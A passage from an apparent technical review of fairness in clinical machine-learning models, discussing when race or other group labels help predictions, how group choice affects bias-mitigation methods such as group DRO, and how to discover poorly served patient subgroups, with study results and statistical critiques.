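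The split-or-merge rule also applies to whether to include ethnicity. Under this rule, a group should have its own estimate if it differs from the rest by more than the standard error of the difference. With 795 patients, and ignoring the other predictors, that standard error is about 0.6 in log odds. Adding ethnicity would then make estimates more accurate for Asian patients only if their risk were at least about 27% when similar White patients' risk was 17%. With 20,413 patients, a risk of 19% would be enough.

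### When separate models help

Two studies of separate models reached opposite results, mainly because one of them held the amount of training data constant.

Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained image models to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They sorted patients into three pairs of Fitzpatrick skin types, from lightest (1 and 2) to darkest (5 and 6), and trained every model on 165 images. Some models were trained on a balanced mixture of all skin types, and others on a single pair. Training only on the pair being tested, rather than on the mixture, raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87 for types 1 and 2 and from 0.86 to 0.89 for types 3 and 4. For types 5 and 6, AUROC was 0.93 either way.

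The team then merged types 1 to 4 into one coarser group and trained a model on 165 images from it. AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for types 1 and 2 and from 0.89 to 0.86 for types 3 and 4, but only the first drop was statistically significant. Coarser grouping therefore lowered performance by making the training images less relevant to each patient.

But merging groups usually gives a developer more data, and this experiment removed that advantage. The researchers had 1,173 usable images of types 1 and 2, 721 of types 3 and 4, and 216 of types 5 and 6. After they set aside 50 test images per pair, the darkest group had about 165 left, and they cut the other groups to match. In practice, merging the two lighter groups would have given the model far more images than either group had alone, which might have outweighed the loss of relevance. The test sets were also so small that an AUROC of 0.87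 has a margin of error of about 0.10, and repeating the training 20 times does not remove that uncertainty if the test images stay the same.

In the other study, the separate models were limited to the data available for each group. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. It compared a model without race, a model that included race and let its effect vary by cancer stage, a model that let every effect vary by race, and a separate model for each of four racial groups. It counted patients as flagged if their predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5%.

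The table shows, for three of the models, the share of recurrences missed and the standardised net benefit, which is the percentage of the greatest possible benefit that a model achieves.

| Group | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | Missed, separate models | Benefit, without race | Benefit, with race | Benefit, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.4% | 62.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
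| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 72.5 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 65.2 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 65.7 | 67.5 | 63.8 |

Adding race improved calibration for Black patients. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. The model without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones.

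The other effects of adding race were mixed. White patients had the lowest recurrence rate, so including race lowered their predicted risks and raised those of most other patients. The model missed about 10 more recurrences among White patients and about 10 fewer among everyone else. False alarms fell for White patients and rose for the other groups. Khor and colleagues conclude that race improved fairness on several measures, but net benefit fell for both White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone would have scored 67.5, higher than any of the models.

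These results are based on small numbers of patients. About 61 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% means about one missed patient instead of six.

Separate models lowered AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Khor and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the groups' small size, and their data support this. Each training round used about 49 recurrences among Asian or Pacific Islander patients. If every predictor category had its own parameter, the model would have had to estimate about 17 parameters from those recurrences.

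### When a group label makes predictions worse

Adding group membership to a model, even as a simple predictor, can harm some patients. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to detect sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, from the records of 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age band reduced the overall error rate in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These increases are weak evidence on their own, because they amount to about three extra errors among 123 older women and one among 49 young men. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the pattern also appeared in the test data.

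They also use an invented example to explain how such harm can occur. In it, a condition affects all young men and all older women in the data, but no young women or older men.

| Group | Patients | With the condition | Errors without labels | Errors with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
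| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

Without sex and age, the model predicts that nobody has the condition. With them, it adds one amount to the predicted risk if the patient is young and another if the patient is female. Either amount alone is enough to flag a patient, so the model also flags every young woman. Training produces this model because it halves total errors. A separate term for each combination of sex and age would prevent the problem, but would need enough patients in every combination.

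The team compared several approaches on six clinical datasets, with groups defined by age and either sex or HIV status. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to a model that doesn't use these traits.

| Prediction task | Patients | Groups | Traits added as predictors | Separate models | Separate models, worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −0.007 | −0.060 | −0.190 |
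| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 6 | +0.001 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Heart patients, first database | 1,341 | 4 | 0.000 | −0.007 | −0.104 |
| Heart patients, second database | 5,289 | 4 | +0.001 | +0.017 | +0.006 |
| Intensive-care score, with HIV status | 7,797 | 4 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.246 |
| Death in intensive care | 25,366 | 6 | 0.000 | +0.033 | +0.011 |

Adding the traits as predictors hardly changed AUROC. Training a separate model for each group raised AUROC for every group in the largest dataset and lowered it most overall in the smallest. But a dataset's total size doesn't reliably predict whether separate models will help, since one group's AUROC fell by 0.246 in a dataset of 7,797 patients.

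The study probably understates what a simple group label can do. Before training, the team balanced the outcomes across groups. This removed differences in how common each condition was, which a simple label corrects most easily. The paper's counts of significant harms are also hard to use. For the sleep apnoea data, which had only six groups, it reports gains for six groups and harms for four. The hypotheses in its printed test are also the wrong way round for detecting harm.

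Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it. Their example uses 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Adding sex and race to a model that predicted death lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men, who could instead get their predictions from the model without sex and race. For Black women, the model that included sex and race was wrong 55.5% of the time, and a separate model lowered that error rate by 33 points.

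Such large gains need checking on new patients. The test set had only about 413 patients across six groups, and the team used the same test results to choose the best of three models and to report the gains. This favours whichever model did well by chance, especially in a small group.

### How often race changes a decision

Using a group label can improve a model's predictions and still make little difference to care. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, took recommended US risk models that use race and made a version of each without it. The new version averaged the original model's estimates for a person across racial groups, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other traits. The researchers then compared the decisions that would follow from each version about statins, drugs to prevent breast cancer,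 and lung cancer scans.

The versions without race were badly calibrated for several groups. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet nearly everyone would have received the same recommendation with or without race in the model. In the table, one unit of benefit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has or would develop the disease, before subtracting the drawbacks of treatment or screening.

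| Disease | Same decision with and without race | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit with race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The extra benefit is small because using race changes decisions mostly for people near the treatment threshold, for whom treating and not treating are almost equally good. The net value of treating a person is their risk minus the threshold. With a threshold of 7.5%, treating someone with a risk of 8.5% is worth 0.01 units. If using race corrects the decision for 2% of people and each correction is worth 0.01 units on average, the total benefit is 2 units per 10,000 people, which matches the cardiovascular result.

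A gain of 2 per 10,000 may not justify using race if doing so causes harm. Coots and colleagues mention concerns that using race could encourage people to see racial differences as biological and could stigmatise patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that attributing worse outcomes to race can distract from the social causes of those outcomes.

One reply is that small gains add up, since 2 per 10,000 is 2,000 units of benefit in a population of 10 million. Some groups also gain more than the average, up to 17 per 10,000. The study used four broad categories, and finer ones can change estimates more. For example, if a model gave the Bangladeshi man in the QRISK3 example a risk of 8% instead of 13%, and the treatment threshold was 10%, he would miss a treatment worth 0.03 units of benefit, or 300 per 10,000 men like him.

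The argument also depends on treatment being available to everyone above the threshold. When treatment is scarce, the cutoff depends on capacity, and a wrong decision can deny care to someone who would clearly benefit. Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population, could get statins. Using race would then add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black people to the existing 533, an increase of 15%.

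These estimates assume that the original models with race are accurate. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model with race would underestimate that group's risk. Including race can therefore make predictions worse when the recorded outcome is less reliable in one group, although it can help when a predictor such as family history is less reliable. The versions without race were also simple averages. Developers who train a new model without race could add other predictors that partly replace it, as the PREVENT team did with neighbourhood deprivation, and this would further reduce the value of including race.

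Some objections to using race don't depend on how it affects decisions. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes how the economist Charles Manski and colleagues questioned the objections that race is a social concept and that it has no established causal link to the illness. Neither fact stops race from improving a prediction, because a predictor only has to be associated with the outcome. But a patient may object if someone of another race with the same test results gets a different recommendation. Khor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between treating similar patients alike and directing more care to groups with worse outcomes.

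Including race also doesn't help every minority group equally. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, a model that included race and ethnicity was the best calibrated in every group. It placed more of the Black and Hispanic women who developed advanced cancer in its higher-risk categories, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did.

### Test each group with and without its label

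Because using the group label affects groups differently, developers should train the model with and without it and compare the two versions on the same new patients, group by group. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues) proposes reporting the smallest gain in any group, which is also the basis of positive-sum fairness.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also check whether a group would get better predictions under another group's label. In their kidney-injury data, the model's error rate for men whose race was recorded as "other" would have been 5.6 points lower if it had treated them as members of any other racial group. A result like this suggests that the model has learned too little about the group, or that the category combines people who have little in common.

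Both checks need enough patients in each group. If the two versions disagree on 5% of a group's patients, detecting a net accuracy gain of two percentage points with 80% power takes about 970 patients in that group, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,900.

Published limits on such tests can look more discouraging. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that with 19 two-valued traits, even data on all 8 billion people would not be enough to establish reliably that every group gains. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the minimum group size. For four groups and a gain of two points, each group needs about 4,000 patients just to keep the test's average error rate to 25%. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which one version of the model is right and the other wrong for every patient. If the versions disagree on only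 5% of patients, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 200.

How often two versions of a model disagree affects whether a difference in their accuracy could be due to chance. Cornelis and colleagues tested whether adding age and race improved predictions of which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Accuracy rose slightly overall but fell by 2.2 percentage points among 696 younger non-White patients, a net loss of 15 correct predictions. That loss would be unlikely to arise by chance if the versions with and without age and race disagreed on 35 of these patients, but it easily could if they disagreed on 139. Audits should therefore report how many predictions became correct and how many became incorrect, as well as the difference in accuracy.

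Cornelis and colleagues concluded that their data could not reliably show a gain as small as 0.2 points, and that a developer would probably keep the model without age and race. When the model instead predicted the length of stay as a number, adding age and race reduced the measured error in all four groups, and their calculations did not show the same limit on testing for a gain. A measure that uses the size of each error can detect smaller improvements than one that counts only right and wrong answers. For a risk model, developers can compare the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, along with calibration in each group.

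Developers need to choose the main measure before seeing the results. In the colorectal cancer study, adding race passes the test for every group except White patients if the measure is missed recurrences. If the measure is net benefit, adding race passes for Hispanic patients and for Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but fails for White and Black patients.

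## Choose the groups used to correct a biased model

When a model performs poorly for some patients, developers can retrain it so that those patients count for more. This retraining requires group labels in the training records, but the finished model doesn't take those labels as an input. Developers usually pick the groups in which they saw the problem, which can be the wrong choice.

### How training methods use group labels

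Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as predictions get further from the recorded outcomes. Let *L*_g be the average loss in group *g*, which has *n*_g of the *n* training patients, and let *K* be the number of groups. Three common methods minimise different quantities:

ordinary training: the sum of (*n*_g/*n*) × *L*_g over all groups

resampling: the sum of (1/*K*) × *L*_g over all groups

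group DRO: the largest *L*_g

Ordinary training gives each patient equal weight, so large groups dominate. Resampling draws equally from every group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in whichever group is worst off, in practice by raising the weight of high-loss groups throughout training.

Suppose group A has 900 patients, group B has 100, and training could produce any of three models.

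| Model | Loss in A | Loss in B | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.23** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | **0.30** | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | **0.34** |

Each method selects a different model. Group DRO selects the third, which is barely better than the second for group B and much worse for group A, so this choice comes close to levelling down.

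With both resampling and group DRO, developers can include the outcome in the group definition. For example, they can use four groups: men with the disease, men without it, women with it and women without it.

### Grouping by the trait that shows the gap

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of groups affects bias mitigation. They trained 306 models on chest X-rays, handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and online comments. Their four mitigation methods were resampling, group DRO, giving each group its own final layer, and training the model to represent all groups alike. They tried 15 groupings with the first two methods and 12 with the other two.

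The experiment is based on a real case, in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data didn't help. Researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model was using as clues to disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When they balanced the test images for these objects, the model worked equally well for both sexes.

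Alloula and colleagues built a similar bias into the data for their own chest X-ray experiment, in which a model had to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that patients with fluid usually had a pacemaker and patients without it usually didn't. This link held for 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers and fluid were unrelated. A model trained in the ordinary way was 90% accurate on images with the same bias as the training data, but only 66% accurate on the test images.

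On the biased images, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower for one sex than for the other, so a developer would naturally try to correct the model by sex. Across the four datasets, grouping by the trait that showed the gap lowered AUROC in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method. (The paper counts four more with no effect, which leaves two unaccounted for.)

The next table gives averages for resampling and group DRO over the four datasets. The "first trait" is the one that showed the gap (sex in the X-rays), and the "artefact" is the misleading clue (the pacemaker).

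| Groups used for correction | Accuracy in the worse-served group of the first trait | Gap between its groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| First trait | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Artefact and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Artefact, outcome and first trait | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by pacemaker and disease worked better for the worse-served sex than grouping by sex. The evidence for this benefit is much stronger than the evidence for harm from grouping by the first trait. The fall from 70.5% to 69.4% is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, about 2.5 points, and each result comes from only three runs.

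The further rise to 79.2% came almost entirely from the digit images. On the chest X-rays, accuracy for the worse-served sex was about 63% without correction and 68% with either of the last two groupings.

The groups didn't have to be perfectly labelled. Even when half of the artefact-and-outcome labels were unreliable, accuracy in the worse-served group averaged 74.1%.

### Why the right groups work

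Alloula and colleagues' explanation is that reweighting helps only if it can bring the training data close to the balanced data used to test the model. Their proportions are easy to check with 800 training images. In the table, the link between the disease and having a pacemaker is assumed to be stronger in men. An image "fits the link" if the patient has both the disease and a pacemaker, or neither.

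| Images | Original data | Balanced by sex | Balanced by pacemaker and disease | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, fits the link | 380 | 380 | 217 | 200 |
| Men, doesn't fit | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Women, fits the link | 320 | 320 | 183 | 200 |
| Women, doesn't fit | 80 | 80 | 320 | 200 |
| Divergence from balanced data | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

The data already contain 400 men and 400 women, so balancing by sex changes nothing. Balancing by disease alone or by pacemaker alone also changes nothing, because half of the patients have the disease and half have a pacemaker.

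The imbalance appears only when disease and pacemaker are considered together. 350 images show both, 350 show neither, and 50 show each of the two mismatched combinations. Resampling brings all four groups to 200, so each mismatched image counts four times as much as before. This removes the link between disease and pacemaker overall, but not within each sex. The two are now both present or both absent in 73% of the men's images and 36% of the women's, so a model that can recognise a patient's sex could still use the pacemaker as a clue to disease. Adding sex to the grouping also removes the link within each sex.

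The bottom row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. With *q* as a row's share in balanced data and *p* as its share in the training data, it is the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*). For the original data, that is

¼ × [ln(0.25/0.475) + ln(0.25/0.025) + ln(0.25/0.4) + ln(0.25/0.1)] = 0.527

The paper's formula swaps the two sets of proportions, which would give 0.344, but its published figures match the version used here.

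Groupings with a lower divergence gave better results, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But almost all the groupings had a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between two clusters. The divergence also can't explain why grouping by sex might be worse than no correction, since both have the same proportions. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the correction methods themselves produce slightly worse models. A developer also can't calculate the divergence without first identifying the artefact and knowing how common each combination will be among future patients.

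### Whether finer groups do harm

Alloula and colleagues also found that dividing groups more finely had no significant effect, and they suggest that developers can do so with little risk. But most of their finer groups were random halves of existing ones, so the results were bound to be about the same. If resampling gives a group a quarter of the weight, it gives each random half an eighth, and every patient counts exactly as much as before.

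They did try one real division, in the online comments. For example, they split comments that mentioned gender by which gender was mentioned. They again found no significant difference, but that dataset had 8,900 comments, so the result may not apply to an ethnic group with 40 patients.

Suppose a hospital has training records from 9,000 White and 1,000 Asian patients, 40 of them Korean. If the developers give the two broad categories equal total weight, Korean patients get 2% of the weight in training. If they instead give equal total weight to White, Korean and other Asian patients, the 40 Korean patients get a third of the weight, and each counts about 83 times as much as in ordinary training. If 6% of the Korean patients had the event, two or three people would represent all Korean patients with the event.

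The effective sample size is a common approximation of how much information weighted data contain. When every group has equal total weight, it is *K*² divided by the sum of 1/*n*_g, where *K* is the number of groups and *n*_g is the number of patients in group *g*. The 10,000 patients contain about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted patients when divided into the two broad categories, but only about 340 when divided into the three groups. With three groups, the model may therefore memorise the Korean patients instead of learning patterns that apply to others.

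Another experiment by Alloula and colleagues suggests that fine groups can also do harm when developers use them to choose between models. It used Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then a second, with more weight on the cases the first got wrong. The method needs group labels only to choose the best version on a separate set of validation images. For chest X-rays, choosing with groups defined by pacemaker and disease gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 without correction. Adding sex to those groups lowered it to 0.68.

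A likely reason is that some validation groups were tiny. In the biased data, men with the disease but no pacemaker made up 1.25% of images, so a validation set of 300 would contain about four such images. Whichever version happened to classify those four correctly would look best.

### Correcting for combinations of traits

Groups defined by several traits did help in a study of real hospital records. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 adult visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. They compared uncorrected models, models corrected for ethnicity and gender separately, and models corrected for every combination of the two.

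They used two correction methods. Multicalibration adjusts a trained model's predictions until they agree with the observed rates in each group. The other trains the model to balance overall accuracy against the false negative rate in the worst-served group. The table gives averages over the intersectional groups, with calibration errors in percentage points.

| Correction | Calibration error, adults | Calibration error, children | Admissions missed, adults |
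|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 11.1 | 14.2% |
| Each trait separately | 7.4 | 8.6 | 13.2% |
| Combinations of traits | 6.5 | 8.0 | 12.5% |

Correcting for combinations of traits helped these groups and left overall AUROC within 0.01 of the uncorrected models' values. The extra benefit over correcting for each trait separately was at most about one percentage point.

The comparison somewhat favours the intersectional method, because Lett and colleagues measured performance in the same groups that this method corrected. It shows that the benefits of correcting for single traits don't fully carry over to combinations of those traits, but not that ethnicity and gender are the best traits to combine.

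The p-values make the results for the smallest groups look much stronger than they are. The smallest group of adults was American Indian or Alaska Native men, with 0.1% of visits. Their calibration error fell from 11.9 points with separate correction to 9.7 with combinations (p < 0.001). Each test used half of the data, which included roughly 80 of their visits. With so few visits and ten risk bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by around ten points. Their false negative rate fell from 21.8% to 20.6%, a difference of less than one patient per test. The p-values are low because they come from 100 random splits of the same records, so they don't show that the difference would recur in new patients.

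The method also ignored any group with less than 0.1% of visits, to avoid overfitting. The adult data had only ten groups, from five broad ethnic categories and two genders, so the study couldn't test whether correcting separately for Korean women would help.

### When the two studies agree

In both studies, correcting for a combination of traits worked better than correcting for each trait alone. The advantage is greatest when errors cancel out within each trait, as in fairness gerrymandering. If a model overestimates risk for Black women and White men and underestimates it for Black men and White women, its average prediction can be right for each race and each sex, in which case correcting for race and sex separately changes nothing. In the X-ray experiment, the combination that mattered was pacemaker and disease.

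They differ on whether it is enough to correct the groups in which the error appears. Multicalibration adjusts predictions to match each group's observed rates, so it can work even if nobody knows why the predictions were wrong. But the correction may fail if the cause of the error changes. Suppose a model overestimates men's risk at one hospital because more men than women there have pacemakers. Lowering all men's predictions will help on average at that hospital, but it will be wrong at another where men and women have pacemakers equally often. Alloula and colleagues tested their models on data in which the misleading link had disappeared, so only removing the model's reliance on that link could help.

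A developer who plans to recalibrate a model for use at the same hospital can therefore start with the groups that show the error. Retraining a model that relies on a misleading clue requires finding the clue first. The chest-drain case suggests balancing the test images for the suspected object to see whether the gap between the sexes disappears. If it does, the developer can group the training images by that object and the disease.

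### Later tests

Grouping by a likely cause has been tested in one small experiment on chest X-rays without an artificial bias. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the algorithm found several poorly served groups, one of which included many pacemaker cases. Using this group in group DRO raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement comes from a few images and could be due to chance.

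Sometimes balancing the training data makes little difference, however developers do it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in a follow-up study, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, while keeping the total the same. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when trained on no older patients as when trained only on them. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 percentage points less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source.

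They attribute this to how the model represents the groups internally. If it represents patients with the same diagnosis similarly across groups, it can apply what it learns from one group to the others; otherwise, it needs examples of each. With two large radiology models, balancing by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race did little. Developers can measure how separate the groups are before deciding which data to collect, although the estimate is unreliable for small groups. The race comparison was only between White and non-White patients, and they warn that finer ethnic groups might give a different result.

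In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) had to make the same compromise, merging all non-White patients in their eye data so that each of the eight groups would have at least 100 images. They trained models to be about equally certain of their diagnoses in every intersectional group. On skin images, with six groups defined by age and gender, the largest gap in sensitivity fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, and overall AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On eye images, with groups defined by age, gender and race, the gap fell from 41 to 31 points, but the merging could hide larger gaps among non-White patients.

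Reweighting can also change how many patients a model flags. In the intensive-care data of Noman and colleagues, it reduced false alarms almost to zero, but median sensitivity fell to about 15–45% across ethnic groups, compared with 70–96% for the original model and the other methods. Accuracy and AUROC still looked good. The team used a fixed threshold of 50% predicted risk to flag patients, so a lower threshold might have restored much of the sensitivity. Developers should check calibration and choose a new threshold after reweighting, because a model trained on a different mix of patients can predict systematically higher or lower risks.

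Group DRO can focus on the wrong patients when there are many groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) describes a test with 18 groups of skin images. The groups with the worst results were not the ones affected by the bias the researchers wanted to remove, which may be why the bias was hard to correct.

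### Correcting small groups when the gap may be noise

In a small group, a measured gap may be due to chance. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts bleeding in people taking antidepressants and another that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Gaps between intersectional groups were larger than gaps between groups defined by one trait, but most were about as large as randomly assigning patients to groups would produce. Retraining a model to remove such gaps would fit it to noise.

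*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) makes a similar point about models that predict how well a treatment will work. Subtracting each group's estimated error from its predictions can increase the differences between groups, because the estimates are noisy. The paper instead recommends correcting only part of the error, and correcting less when the estimate is less certain.

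Suppose a model overestimates a group's risk by three percentage points, but the developer's estimate of this error has a standard error of six points. Subtracting the full estimate would leave a typical error of six points, twice as large as with no correction. If *b* is the true error and σ is the standard error of its estimate, the best share of the estimate to subtract is *b*²/(*b*² + σ²), which here is 20%. This would leave a typical error of about 2.7 points, slightly less than the original three. A developer doesn't know *b*, but can replace *b*² with an estimate of how much the error varies between groups, as in partial pooling. With 100 times as many patients, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the best share to subtract would be close to 100%.

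## Search for poorly served patients without fixed categories

The audits and corrections described so far all need someone to name the groups first. Developers can also start from a model's errors and look for what the affected patients have in common.

### Hidden subtypes of one disease

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different on a scan, and some are harder to detect than others. If the records contain only that label, a model can miss most cases of one type without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

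One way to find poorly served patients is to label subtypes in advance. A hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. When a radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance, sensitivity proved to be only 91.1% for cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of all fractures but about seven of the twelve the model missed. This method only finds subtypes that the radiologist thinks to label.

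Another way to find poorly served patients is to look through a model's errors. A chest X-ray model detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall figure mostly reflected treated patients because 80% of the test cases had a drain.

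The third way is to have an algorithm cluster images that the model represents similarly, then compare clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so comparing them would have led a reviewer to the drains. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at recognising abnormal images with metal hardware, such as screws, than those with worn joints, but hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

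*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can fail. During training, a network learns to ignore variation that doesn't help with the diagnosis, such as differences in how staff took the image. Clusters based on the network's representation may therefore mix high-quality and low-quality images, even if image quality causes the errors.

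Hidden stratification is still a problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that models can fail on rare or aggressive variants despite excellent overall results.

Thyroid cancer is a well-measured example. In *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell benign from malignant nodules, using 360,455 ultrasound images from 123,301 patients in China. Papillary cancer made up 95.9% of the cancers, follicular cancer 3.3% and medullary cancer 0.8%. The paper reports that the AUROC for papillary cancer was over 46% higher than for follicular cancer and 30% higher than for medullary cancer. If these are percentage points, like the paper's figures for improvement, the model was barely better than guessing for follicular cancer. Most researchers would not have noticed this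 gap, since 44 of 48 recent papers on such models reported only an overall AUROC or the AUROC for papillary cancer.

The team then kept the number of images of the rarer cancers fixed and added more images of papillary cancer. Performance on the rarer cancers rose at first and then fell. Some of what the model learned from papillary cancer also applied to the others, but with enough papillary images, conflicting features outweighed this benefit. Separate models for each type did better than the shared one, though performance was still lower on the rarer types. A hospital would also find it hard to know which model to use, because doctors usually learn the type of cancer from a tissue sample after the scan.

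Yao and colleagues instead trained one network to balance its accuracy on common and rare subtypes and to learn similar representations of both. AUROC rose by 0.21 for follicular cancer and 0.11 for medullary cancer, without falling for papillary cancer. But the method needed subtype labels for the training images, so it works only after someone has identified the subtypes.

### Automated subgroup discovery

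When records contain many traits, software can search combinations of them for groups that a model serves poorly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, AFISP. The user supplies a trained model, records of patients who were not in its training data, a performance measure and a list of traits that could define groups.

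The team tried it on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die or need unplanned or prolonged intensive care. They used data from 60,998 stays at five hospitals, with 91 traits that included more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and how the patient was admitted.

In the first of its two stages, AFISP estimates the model's expected error for each patient from the 91 traits and selects the patients with the largest expected errors. A single unlucky prediction has little effect because the estimate also depends on similar patients. The model's AUROC was 0.986 across all patients but 0.919 in the worst 5% of patients. The team set a minimum of 0.944, the score of a comparison model, and found that AUROC fell below it in the worst 10%.

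In the second stage, a rule-learning algorithm looks for combinations of up to three traits that distinguish the worst 10% from everyone else. AFISP then measures AUROC among all patients who fit each rule and keeps the groups that fall clearly below the minimum. Thirteen groups remained, including these five.

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84) |
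| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94) |

Neither age nor sex defined any of the 13 groups. Nine of the groups combined several traits, so an audit that checked one trait at a time would have missed them.

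An exhaustive search finds more groups than AFISP but is harder to use. A program that checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two traits flagged 748, including AFISP's 13, but many of the 748 contained mostly the same patients. In simulations with one planted problem group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%. That test was fairly easy, because the group's outcomes were completely random and it made up a quarter of the data, while the smallest group in the hospital data made up 0.5%.

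The model was not trained on the hospital patients, but Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same patients to find the groups and to test them. A search tends to pick groups for which the model performed badly partly by chance, so it would probably perform somewhat better for these groups in new patients. The paper's p-values also look too small. For patients with lung disease and no infection, the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, even though the confidence interval includes the minimum of 0.944. This could happen if the test treated 100 resamples of the same patients as 100 independent results.

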